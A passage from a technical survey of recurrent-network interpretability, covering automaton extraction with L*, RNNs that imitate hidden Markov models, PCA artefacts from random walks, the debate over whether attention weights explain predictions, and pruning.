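This second example seems less damaging than the first, because the unlimited counting appears only when Kolen pools points with different speeds. A single point at one speed produces at most three different pairs of runs, which a finite automaton can easily describe. The example still shows that a claim about the kind of machine is also a claim about what the observer measured.

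Some researchers tried to avoid the problem by changing the network. Das and Mozer built a system called DOLCE that clusters the hidden states during training, on the assumption that the true state belongs to a finite set and that inaccurate weights have blurred it. Others argued that ordinary training can be enough. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* describes networks that trained only on short strings but often classified every test string correctly, at lengths of up to 1,000, and concludes that they emulate finite automata. Long strings are a good test of Kolen's first argument, because small differences in a sensitive network would have grown enormously over 1,000 steps. But they can't test his point about how the state space is divided. The rule $x' = x/2 + s/2$ halves every difference at each step, so it isn't sensitive to small differences,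 yet it still yields a different machine for each division.

Kolen accepted that none of this matters to an engineer who wants only the automaton and will throw the network away, but it does matter if the automaton is supposed to explain the network.

### Refining the machine with counterexamples

Weiss and colleagues let the network's answers determine the number of states. They used L\*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987, which learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a particular string is acceptable, which is easy to answer by running the network. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it is not, requests a string on which it fails. Nobody can run the network on every string, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the second kind of query with regions of the hidden state:

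1. Start with all hidden states in a single region.
2. Let L\* propose an automaton with no redundant states.
3. Extract a second automaton from the regions, as Omlin and Giles did, and explore the two in parallel.
4. When they conflict, run the network on the strings in question. If the proposed automaton is wrong, give L\* the string as a counterexample. If the regions are wrong, split one of them and start the comparison again.
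5. Stop when the two automata agree or the time runs out.

Suppose the strings 01 and 11 lead to the same region, but the proposed automaton puts them in different states. Since it has no redundant states, some continuation must be accepted after one string and rejected after the other. Suppose the proposed automaton accepts 010 and rejects 110. The automaton made from the regions has to classify 010 and 110 the same way, so at least one of the two automata is wrong, and running the network on these strings shows which.

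The method guarantees that every counterexample is genuine, and that actual inputs to the network justify every separate state in the final automaton and every split of a region. The automaton therefore cannot be more complicated than the network's behaviour. This is a good answer to the objection that the observer invents the states. For example, if the one-unit network accepts whenever $x$ is at least ½, L\* will never produce a machine that remembers two symbols, because no string would require it.

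The method doesn't guarantee that the automaton is equivalent to the network. The two automata can agree and both be wrong, and in one experiment the search stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the LSTM poorly. The method's guarantee also covers only which strings the network accepts. An RNN that stores a single bit and one that stores its entire input history will yield the same automaton if they accept the same strings, so the automaton describes what the network computes but not how its hidden state computes it.

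The results were best for networks that had learned a simple rule. The method recovered each of seven standard test languages, whose automata have at most five states, from a GRU in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata and recovered exactly the intended language from 36 of them. For comparison, they tried extracting automata by cutting each unit's range in two. This had not produced a complete automaton after 1,000 seconds, and the partial ones often had more than 60,000 states.

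Balanced parentheses are a harder case because no finite automaton can follow unlimited nesting. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on strings nested up to 11 deep. Each counterexample added one level to the extracted automaton, which reached a depth of 8 for both networks. When they searched for counterexamples with random strings instead, the automaton reached a depth of only 2 for the GRU and 3 for the LSTM.

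The search also exposed mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. The GRU had classified all roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, but it accepted a string with unbalanced parentheses. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses was right on all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings, but it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The search found this error in less than two seconds.

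For the email network, though, the method did not yield a usable explanation. After about three minutes, L\* produced a candidate automaton with 134 states, but its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned. This failure is still more useful than a small automaton that misdescribes the network.

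### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Like the email network, an explanation can look perfect until someone tests it on unusual inputs. Friedman and colleagues, whose compressed models matched the originals on familiar bracket patterns but failed on new ones, also tested a simplification from work on RNNs. They grouped the vectors that control attention into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. This too was less faithful on unfamiliar patterns. The models were small Transformers rather than RNNs, so the results point to a risk for extracted automata but don't show how large it is.

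The errors suggest that the simplified models failed because the leading directions captured coarse features, such as whether a bracket's nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the model needed for new patterns. On brackets nested 11 or 12 deep, just beyond the training maximum of 10, a version with eight directions failed in cases where the original succeeded.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. The models were trained on Java, and their simplified versions matched them less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The match worsened most for words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying a single attention head (one of the parts that select which earlier text to use) reduced agreement on these words to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages. The gap was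 not noticeable on Java code nested more deeply than the training code. How much a simplification reduces agreement depends on whether predicting the new text requires the information it removed.

Choosing the directions or clusters from more varied data might help, but it may not be enough if an important feature accounts for little of the variance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives an example from a small feed-forward network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. With two principal components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly. Although the data contained both features, it needed at least four components to identify the hard one better than chance.

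The obvious way to check an extracted automaton is to compare it with the network on strings much longer than those used to build it. Weiss and colleagues did this for the networks trained on random automata and found about 99.9% agreement even on strings of length 1,000.

### Networks trained to imitate hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a state machine that moves between states at random and emits a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on the current state. An observer sees only the symbols.

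Choe, Shin and Spencer (2017), in *Probabilistic Interpretations of Recurrent Neural Networks*, interpret the hidden state of an RNN that predicts the next symbol from a hidden Markov model (HMM). The ideal predictor tracks the probability of each of the HMM's hidden states, given the symbols so far, and they interpret the RNN's hidden state as a compressed, nonlinear version of these probabilities. For an HMM with two states, the probabilities reduce to one number between 0 and 1, so even a perfect predictor could have a continuous range of hidden states, with no separate cluster for each state of the machine. They show that a suitable compressed version would give the right predictions, but not that a trained network contains one.

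Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained RNNs to generate an HMM's symbols instead of reading them. The simplest HMM had two states and switched between them with a probability of 0.05 per step. One state emitted the first symbol 99% of the time, the other emitted the third symbol 99% of the time, and both emitted the second symbol the remaining 1%. The other HMMs were chains of three to five states, a three-state machine in which each state could lead to any other, and a ring of four states.

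The networks they analysed in detail had 150 hidden units with ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero. Their only input was 100 fresh random numbers at each step. Since no single sequence is correct, training compared whole batches of generated sequences with batches from the HMM.

Torre and colleagues found only one fixed point in this network, whereas the three-bit flip-flop has a stable fixed point for each state. Noise therefore did not seem to be switching the network between stable fixed points. Without input, the network settled at its one fixed point from every random starting state they tried. With noise, its state went round a closed orbit, always in the same direction, lingering in slow regions where one output dominated and passing quickly between them. The fixed point is real but explains little, because the network generates its symbols only when noise keeps it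 away from that point.

The slow regions don't always correspond to the states of the HMM either. For the longer chains, the networks produced the intermediate mixtures of symbols by changing the alignment between the output weights and the plane of the orbit, without adding a region for each extra state. Counting the regions in a network that imitated a five-state chain would therefore not reveal five states. For the three-state machine and the ring, by contrast, the networks had several orbits, each connecting a different pair of slow regions.

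It is also unclear how closely the networks imitate the timing of the HMM. In the two-state machine, the time between switches averages 1/0.05 = 20 steps, with a standard deviation of about 19.5. A network that switched exactly every 20 steps would match it on three of the four measures that Torre and colleagues used: symbol frequencies, number of changes, and transition frequencies from one step to the next. The fourth measure, a distance between whole sequences, could reveal a difference, but it condenses everything into one number. Torre and colleagues describe the trained networks' switching as quasi-periodic, so a histogram of the times between switches would be a valuable check.

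### Kick neurons

To explain how the two-state network switches, Torre and colleagues divided its hidden states by how soon the dominant output would change. The change took more than eight steps on average in the slow regions, or clusters, and fewer than two in the fast transitions. Between them were "kick zones", where small disturbances grew in a few directions instead of shrinking.

Six hidden units, which Torre and colleagues called kick neurons, behaved differently in the three zones. In a cluster their total input was strongly negative, so the ReLU set their output to zero. In a kick zone the input was close to zero, so a little noise could turn them on, and during a transition it was positive. There were three kick neurons for each direction of switching, and each group of three excited its own members and inhibited the other group. Two larger populations, with about 70 units in all,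 accumulated the noise and passed it on to the kick neurons.

This account predicts that silencing the kick neurons should stop the switching. Torre and colleagues ran the network with and without the intervention, using the same starting states and the same random inputs, so that any difference had to come from the intervention. They tried four changes:

- When they silenced a group of kick neurons, the network stayed in its current cluster.
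- When they removed the noise input to the population that drives those neurons, it also stayed there.
- When they doubled the kick neurons' activity or the noise that drove them, the state overshot the next cluster.
- When they changed units outside the noise-accumulating populations, the network kept switching.

This is strong evidence that the network needs the kick neurons to switch, but weaker evidence that they *start* a transition. Doubling a silent neuron's activity leaves it silent, so doing this could affect only transitions already under way. Doubling the noise that drives a silent neuron can turn it on, but Torre and colleagues report an overshoot, not an earlier switch. A more direct test would be to turn the kick neurons on briefly while the state is deep inside a cluster and see whether a switch follows almost at once. Silencing randomly chosen groups of three other units would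 also show how unusual the six are.

### Smooth curves from a random walk

Torre and colleagues found the orbits by plotting the hidden states along the first two principal components. Such plots need caution because PCA can produce a smooth curve from pure noise. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved this for random walks, where each position is the previous one plus an independent random step, in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. They were studying how a network's weights move during training, but the mathematics applies to any such path.

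For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, component $k$ explains a share

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

of the variance. The first component therefore explains 61% and the second 15%, even though the walk has no preferred direction. The position along component $k$ at step $t$ of $n$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t / n)$. The first component is half a cosine wave and the second is a full one, so plotting one against the other gives a smooth arc. Other pairs of components give curves with loops. A researcher could easily take such a plot for the path of an orderly computation.

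A random walk moves far only over many steps, so slow changes account for most of its variance, and PCA puts the slowest first. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the projections matched the predicted curves very closely.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to Torre and colleagues' networks. With 150 units, a path would have to be much shorter than 150 steps to meet the condition on dimensions. The networks also return to a fixed point when the noise stops, which a random walk would not do. A better comparison is a walk with a constant pull towards the centre, which Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed:

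$$x_t = (1 - \alpha)\,x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

Here $\xi_t$ is the random step and $\alpha$ is the strength of the pull. At first this process spreads out like an ordinary random walk. In many dimensions, it then wanders at an almost constant distance from the centre, equal to $1/\sqrt{\alpha(2-\alpha)}$ times the typical step length. For $\alpha = 0.1$ this is about 2.3 step lengths. Without noise the process settles at a single point, and with stronger noise it moves farther out. Torre and colleagues report both features for their networks, but since this process has them too, neither can establish that the orbit is more than noise around a stable point.

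The size of the orbit is weak evidence for another reason. The update rule that Torre and colleagues print has no bias term:

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t)$$

Since ReLU(2$z$) = 2 ReLU($z$), doubling every input to a network that starts at zero doubles every later hidden state, whether or not the network is trained. The orbit must therefore grow in proportion to the standard deviation of the noise. Torre and colleagues report that it instead grows in proportion to the variance, so the trained networks may have had biases that the printed equation omits. They also compare the mechanism to stochastic resonance, in which the strength of the noise helps to set the rhythm. Under the printed equation, however, doubling the noise would double all the output scores, and the dominant output would still change at the same steps.

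Other findings are evidence against the orbit being merely an artefact of PCA. A random walk passes along its curve once, whereas these networks went round the same orbit repeatedly and in one direction. A random walk that is pulled equally from all sides has no preferred direction of rotation. The findings don't rule out one simple alternative, a linear system that spirals towards its fixed point while noise keeps pushing it away.

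The test of noise sensitivity excludes that too. Torre and colleagues took starting states in the clusters and in the transitions, and ran the network 30 times from each with different random inputs. From a cluster, the paths spread apart, and some crossed to the other side while others stayed. From a transition, they remained close together. No linear system with noise of constant strength can do this. If two runs of $h_t = J h_{t-1} + \xi_t$ start from the same state but receive different noise, $\xi$ and $\xi'$, the difference between them after $k$ steps is

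$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} J^{\,k-i}\,(\xi_i - \xi'_i)$$

The starting state does not appear in this expression, so the paths would spread equally fast wherever they start. This holds for the random walk, the walk with a pull and the noisy spiral, in any projection.

The training history also gives some evidence that the orbit is real. Early in training, the same kind of plot showed the network staying near a single point. The orbit appeared later, after a brief unstable phase, at about the time the switching rate reached its final level. If PCA alone had produced the orbit, it should have been visible from the start. The experiments on the kick neurons do not depend on the plot, since silencing three units would not stop the output from switching if the orbit existed only in the projection.

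Torre and colleagues did not include a random walk for comparison. The most useful control would be a linear model with noise, fitted to the network's activity and plotted the same way, because it would show how much of the orbit's shape needs the nonlinear mechanism.

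## The dispute over attention weights in recurrent text classifiers

Some text classifiers have an attention layer, which gives each word a weight between 0 and 1. A heat map of these weights can be read as showing which words led to the classification. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that such maps are largely misleading. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace's experiments didn't prove this. Zhou and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that the validity of explanations can be controversial. Much of the dispute is about whether an explanation still counts if a very different one would fit the same output.

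### From hidden states to a verdict

Most of the networks in the dispute use a bidirectional LSTM. One LSTM reads the text from left to right, another reads it from right to left, and the hidden state $h_i$ at position $i$ joins their two states. The attention layer scores each position, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the weighted hidden states. A linear classifier reads the sum:

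$$e_i = v^\top \tanh(W h_i + b), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}, \qquad z = w^\top \sum_i \alpha_i h_i + c$$

Training sets $W$, $b$, $v$, $w$ and $c$. For a sentiment classifier, a positive $z$ means a favourable verdict, with probability $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, rewrite $z$ as a weighted average of scores for the individual positions:

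$$z = \sum_i \alpha_i s_i, \qquad s_i = w^\top h_i + c$$

The position score $s_i$ is the value $z$ would take if position $i$ had all the weight.

For example, the text "a brilliant film" might have attention scores of 0, 2.08 and 0. Their exponentials are 1, 8 and 1, so the weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The table gives invented position scores for two networks that share these weights.

| Word at the position | Weight | Position score, network A | Position score, network B |
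|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0 | 2.3 |
| brilliant | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 |
| film | 0.1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Weighted average $z$ | | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Both networks have the same heat map and assign a probability of 92% to the favourable class. Swapping the weights of "a" and "brilliant" lowers $z$ to 0.3 and the probability to 57% in network A, but only to 2.33 and 91% in network B.

In network A, each hidden state depends only on its own word. In network B, the two LSTMs have spread information from "brilliant" to its neighbours, so the hidden state at every position encodes the sentiment. A bidirectional LSTM can always mix words in this way, so the attention weight on a position applies to a hidden state that may reflect several words.

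The effect of a weight also depends on the position scores. If a researcher sets $\alpha_i$ to zero and rescales the other weights to sum to one, $z$ changes by

$$\frac{\alpha_i\,(z - s_i)}{1 - \alpha_i}$$

Removing the weight on "brilliant" lowers $z$ from 2.4 to 0 in network A. In network B it leaves $z$ unchanged, because the score at that position equals the average. The heat map is the same for both networks because it shows only the weights.

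### Very different weights, almost the same prediction

Jain and Wallace trained networks on seven binary classification tasks: the sentiment of Treebank sentences and IMDB reviews, the topic of newsgroup posts and of news articles, drug reactions in tweets, and diabetes and type of anaemia in hospital discharge summaries. They also included question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They argued that if attention weights explain predictions faithfully, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

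For the first comparison, they held the attention weights fixed and measured each word's gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in that word. They compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradient using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the bidirectional LSTMs and from 0.48 to 0.84 for an encoder that processes each word separately, like network A. On IMDB, τ was 0.37 with the LSTM, so the rankings agreed on just over two thirds of word pairs. Deleting words one at a time instead of taking gradients gave similarly weak correlations for the LSTMs.

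A low τ is hard to interpret because a long text has many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this problem, but noise should also have lowered the measured agreement between gradients and word deletion. Yet on average, these two measures agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention.

They then shuffled each text's weights 100 times without changing the hidden states. The median change in the output was often small, even for texts where one position had a large weight.

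Finally, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and about 0.69, its maximum, when they have no position in common. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. In one negative movie review, the original heat map highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the predicted probability that the review was positive was 0.01 with both.

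Discharge summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the attention weights on these often changed the prediction considerably, and the search found only alternatives similar to the original weights. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words, when present, are nearly conclusive evidence of diabetes. The positions of these words would then have scores far from the average, as "brilliant" does in network A.

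### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections and four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the layer that computes them, although that layer trains together with the rest of the network, and had chosen new weights separately for each text. Their search therefore showed that other weights would give the same output, but not that any trained network would produce those weights.

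The other objection was that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". A binary classifier combines its position scores into one number, $z$, so many sets of weights must give the same result. With $T$ positions, the weights have to satisfy only two equations, one for their sum and one for $z$. If $z$ lies between the lowest and highest position scores, this leaves $T - 2$ dimensions of alternatives, or 177 for an average IMDB review of 179 words. Alternatives are therefore to be expected, but how different they can be depends on the network.

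Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own and ran them on six of the binary tasks. The table gives F1 scores for four of those tasks. The "word-by-word model" is a small network that processes each word without context, and its columns show which attention weights it used.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, uniform weights | Word-by-word model, uniform | Word-by-word model, its own | Word-by-word model, LSTM's | Word-by-word model, adversary's |
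|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Treebank | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained LSTMs that gave every position the same attention weight. On the newsgroup and news tasks, this lowered F1 by less than 1 percentage point, so they dropped both tasks, reasoning that attention can't explain much where the model doesn't need it. But a trained network can still depend on attention even if another network could do the same task without it. When Tutek and Šnajder trained a network with ordinary attention on the newsgroup posts and then made its attention weights uniform, its F1 fell by 9.8 percentage points.

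Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more models from different random starts to see how much attention weights vary with the random start alone. The weights hardly changed on the Treebank but varied widely on summaries for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights Jain and Wallace found for those summaries less remarkable.

On all four tasks in the table, the simpler word-by-word model did better with the LSTM's frozen attention weights than with uniform weights or weights it learned itself. The LSTM's weights therefore tend to fall on words that are informative even without context. This is good evidence that the weights aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words.

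**A trained adversary.** They trained a complete second network to match the first one's predictions with different attention weights, by minimising

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between the two networks' predicted probabilities, the second grows with the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the terms. On every task in the table, Wiegreffe and Pinter found an adversary whose attention weights had an average JSD above 0.4 from the original's and whose F1 was about the same. On IMDB, one adversary reached a JSD of 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905. On the diabetes task, F1 fell to 0.690 at a similar JSD of 0.646. They concluded that attention weights are easy to manipulate, but much less so than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested.

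Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave an adversary's weights to the word-by-word model. The model performed poorly with them on every task except anaemia, which they take as evidence that ordinary training captures something meaningful that the adversary's weights lack. But an adversary could carry the effect of "brilliant" to the position of "a" and then put all its weight there. Its weights would correctly identify the position it used, but the word-by-word model would receive only the word "a" at that position. The poor results therefore don't show that the adversary's weights misdescribe the adversary.

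The adversary is also a different network, with its own hidden states. Jain and Wallace kept the original network but substituted attention weights it would not have produced, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter trained another network that produces the alternative weights itself. Neither experiment directly shows how far the original network's weights explain its predictions.

### Why the weights often matter so little

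Other studies support Jain and Wallace's suspicion that the recurrent encoder causes the problem. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested models that classified reviews or sorted questions by topic. In one type of model, GRUs processed the text and the final attention layer weighted whole sentences. They removed either the sentence with the largest weight or another sentence chosen at random, then rescaled the remaining weights. In 84% to 90% of the test documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. When only one removal changed it, the sentence removed was usually the one with the largest weight, so the weights carried some information about importance.

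They then removed positions in order of attention weight until the decision changed, and compared this with removing them in an order based on the gradient with respect to each weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. In models without an encoder, decisions changed after far fewer removals, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. We should expect this if mixing between positions is the main reason attention weights mislead.

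The gradient of $z$ with respect to $\alpha_i$ is the position score $s_i$, which the heat map omits. Multiplying the weight by this gradient gives $\alpha_i s_i$, the position's exact contribution to $z$. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that weights combined with their gradients predict importance better than weights alone.

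Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how similar an LSTM's hidden states are within a text. The average cosine similarity between each state and the mean of all the states ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets, and was much lower for random vectors. If the states are nearly alike, changing the attention weights barely changes their weighted average. In Yelp reviews, punctuation also received 28.6% of the attention despite making up only 11% of the tokens, perhaps because the states at punctuation marks summarise the text.

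Like PCA, this similarity measure ignores the output weights, so similar states could still differ in the one direction that affects the prediction. Tutek and Šnajder's position scores avoid this problem. In their network for news topics, a single position gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.89. Most positions would have been enough for the prediction, as in network B.

Both groups then trained networks that mix less information between words. Tutek and Šnajder penalised the distance between each hidden state and the vector that represents its word at the input. On IMDB this lowered F1 only from 88.3% to 87.1%, but shuffling the attention weights now reduced performance by 43.3 percentage points instead of 13.4. In preliminary tests, adding LSTM layers made shuffling matter less, and shuffling an ordinary three-layer network's attention weights on IMDB reduced performance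 by only 1.4 points. Mohankumar and colleagues penalised similarity between hidden states directly. People preferred the resulting heat maps on 72.3% of the Yelp samples, but this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. These methods can help build a classifier whose attention matters, but they can't explain one already trained without them.

### What the two papers disagree about

Most of the findings are compatible. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the weak correlations, and their adversarially trained models can also make nearly the same predictions with quite different weights. They disagree with Jain and Wallace about how easily this happens and, above all, about what it implies.

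Jain and Wallace's argument depends on the assumption that similar decisions should have similar interpretations, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* identifies behind many tests of faithfulness. This assumption isn't always true. A review may contain both "brilliant" and "superb", either of which would be enough for a favourable prediction. Moving the attention weight from one to the other leaves the prediction unchanged, but both words are good reasons for it. In such cases, it is sound to reply that attention weights can give an explanation without giving the only one. Jain and Wallace allow for such cases, though they think a model should then highlight all the plausible explanations.

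The distinction doesn't make the heat map that highlighted "waste" a valid explanation of the verdict. The word "was" is not another reason to dislike a movie, and the alternative weights probably produced the same verdict because the hidden state at "was" also encoded it. The original weights still accurately record how the network averaged its hidden states. But it would be wrong to say that the verdict was unfavourable *because* the network gave weight to the position of "waste", since it would have been unfavourable anyway.

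Deleting words from the text, instead of moving attention weights, could distinguish the two cases. If "brilliant" and "superb" are each sufficient, the prediction should change only when both are deleted. If the LSTM has spread the effect of a single word to other positions, deleting that word should change the prediction even though moving the weight off its position does not.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concede more than their title suggests. They agree that it makes sense to ask for a unique explanation when trying to understand how inputs lead to outputs, and that their own results should worry anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation". Their strongest disagreement concerns plausible explanations, which Jain and Wallace did not test with human readers. It seems that a heat map from a bidirectional LSTM can suggest which words to investigate, but that showing those words caused the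 output requires further evidence about that particular network.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The explanatory value of attention is still debated, according to *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), though heat maps remain in use for biomedical texts. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) defends its heat maps of legal cases with Wiegreffe and Pinter's distinction, but also checks how the predictions change without the highest-weighted sentences. The check is a better defence than the distinction, because even a partial explanation has to be correct about the part it covers.

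More of the recent work relies on interventions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that inspecting weights without changing anything cannot establish causes. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), which studies language models, first verifies that its intervention moves 16–24% of the attention, then tests whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Without the first step, a null result could mean that the intervention had failed to move the attention.

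Some interventions are weak tests of faithfulness. *CVTA* (2026), which presents a model for predicting irregular time series, sets the weights of the three most attended or three least attended variables to zero and measures the change in error. It counts the near-zero effect of removing the least attended variables as evidence of faithfulness. But removing tiny weights hardly changes a weighted average unless the values they multiply are extreme, so this result was likely whether or not the weights were faithful. Comparing the attention ranking with a gradient ranking, as Serrano and Smith did, would be a harder test.

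*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions within a set tolerance and if training has prepared the model for the states those interventions produce. The second condition resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to detached weights, and Jain and Wallace's shuffled weights would fail it.

### Using the tests on projections and pruned networks

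Pruning can fail the same condition, because a pruned network may enter states that never occurred in training. Retraining avoids this problem but produces a different network. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) nevertheless retrains text classifiers after masking the allegedly important words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests need some adaptation, because most of the networks that researchers project or prune have no attention layer.

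| Test for attention | Version for a projection | Version for pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform weights | Keep the same number of random directions | Remove the same number of weights at random |
| Random seeds | Compare the leading directions of several trained networks | Compare the surviving weights of several trained networks |
| Frozen weights in a simpler model | Train a separate classifier on the projected states | Keep the pattern of surviving connections and train new weights |
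| Trained adversary | Search for very different directions that preserve the output | Search for a pruned network with few of the same weights and the same output |

The comparison with random choices takes little work, and a method that does no better than random has identified nothing special. Comparing seeds takes more care because the order of hidden units is arbitrary, so the researcher has to match them first. The test with a simpler model is the weakest of the four, since a separate classifier can read information that the original network never uses.

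Searching for an alternative should be most revealing for pruning. Suppose a network's answer is the sign of $h_1 + h_2$, and the two units always have the same nonzero value. Removing either unit leaves every answer unchanged, so pruning can produce two networks with no hidden unit in common. Either unit is enough for the task, but the intact network uses both. Training a simplified model from scratch can also produce alternatives. Zhou and colleagues, for example, found eight equivalent versions of the simplified Deepcode.

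## Pruning networks that reproduce chaotic systems

Researchers have long pruned recurrent networks hoping to make the remaining weights easier to interpret. Giles and Omlin (1994), in *Pruning recurrent neural networks for improved generalization performance*, trained networks on strings from two small formal grammars, then pruned and retrained them. The pruned networks classified new strings better. In a conference paper with the same title, Omlin and Giles add that automata extracted from pruned networks came closer to the rules the networks were supposed to learn. This is a good reason to prune when the goal is to recover those rules, but the extracted automata reveal less about the unpruned networks, which may have followed different rules before retraining.

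The idea of judging a weight by its effect instead of its size is just as old. Pedersen and Hansen (1994), in *Recurrent Networks*, used the curvature of the error and reported tentative pruning results. In the simplest version of this approach, setting a weight $w$ to zero in a fully trained network raises the error by about $\tfrac{1}{2}Hw^2$, where $H$ is the curvature along that weight. Removing a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 200 therefore raises the error by about 1, twice as much as removing a weight of 1 with a curvature of 1.

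A later independent project pruned over 90% of the weights of small RNNs trained on logic problems and drew the rest as graphs. One network had to output −1, −1, 1 in an endless loop. Its graph had two units of memory, $a$ and $b$, instead of the ring of three units its developer expected. If −1 means false and 1 means true, the network outputs $b$, then simultaneously replaces $a$ with "$a$ equals $b$" and $b$ with "not $a$".

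| Step | $a$ | $b$ | Output | Next $a$ | Next $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | −1 | False | False |
| 2 | False | False | −1 | True | True |
| 3 | True | True | 1 | True | False |

After the third step, the network returns to its starting state. The graph is a complete explanation, but the developer had designed the networks to be readable. Training penalised nonzero weights, and a special activation function let a single unit compute a logic gate. For a larger network that switched between four logic gates, the developer could explain how the network tracked the current gate but not how it applied that gate.

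### How a small weight can sustain a memory

Suppose a network has two linear units and no input. At each step, each unit keeps 0.95 of its own value and receives 0.05 of the other's:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix}$$

If both units start at 1, each one's next value is 0.95 + 0.05 = 1, so the network holds this state forever. A size-based rule would remove the weights of 0.05 first. Removing them lowers both values by 5% at every step, so after 100 steps only $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, of the original value is left. In a network without recurrence, the 5% error would occur only once.

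The intact network has an eigenvalue of 1 along (1, 1) and one of 0.9 along (1, −1), so it retains the average of the two units while their difference decays. Without the small weights, both eigenvalues are 0.95, so the average and the difference decay with a time constant of about 20 steps. Rounding small weights to zero is therefore risky in a network that is only approximately sparse, such as a 432-parameter RNN that researchers have not managed to explain fully.

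Raising the two remaining weights to 1 seems to repair the pruned network:

| Network | From (1, 1), after 100 steps | From (1, 0), after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Small weights removed | (0.006, 0.006) | (0.006, 0) |
| Small weights removed, others raised to 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

The repaired network passes every test in which both units start at the same value, but it stores two separate numbers instead of the one shared average that the intact network stores.

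A large weight can also be unnecessary. Moore and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Using noise to probe recurrent neural network structure and prune synapses*, point out that even a strong connection is redundant if the signal can reach the same unit by other routes. To find such connections, they feed random noise to every unit and record how the units' activities $x_i$ vary together. They keep the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$ with probability

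$$p_{ij} = K\,|w_{ij}|\,\mathrm{Var}(x_i \mp x_j)$$

with a minus sign for positive weights and a plus sign for negative ones. The constant $K$ sets how many connections survive. A positive weight of 1 between units whose difference has a variance of 0.1 gets a probability of $0.1K$, whereas a weight of 0.2 between units whose difference has a variance of 2 gets $0.4K$. Surviving weights are divided by $p_{ij}$, which keeps every weight the same on average. Moore and Chaudhuri prove that this approximately preserves the eigenvalues, and so the dynamics, but only for a restricted class of networks with symmetric connections and strong leak.

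### Learning a chaotic system from data

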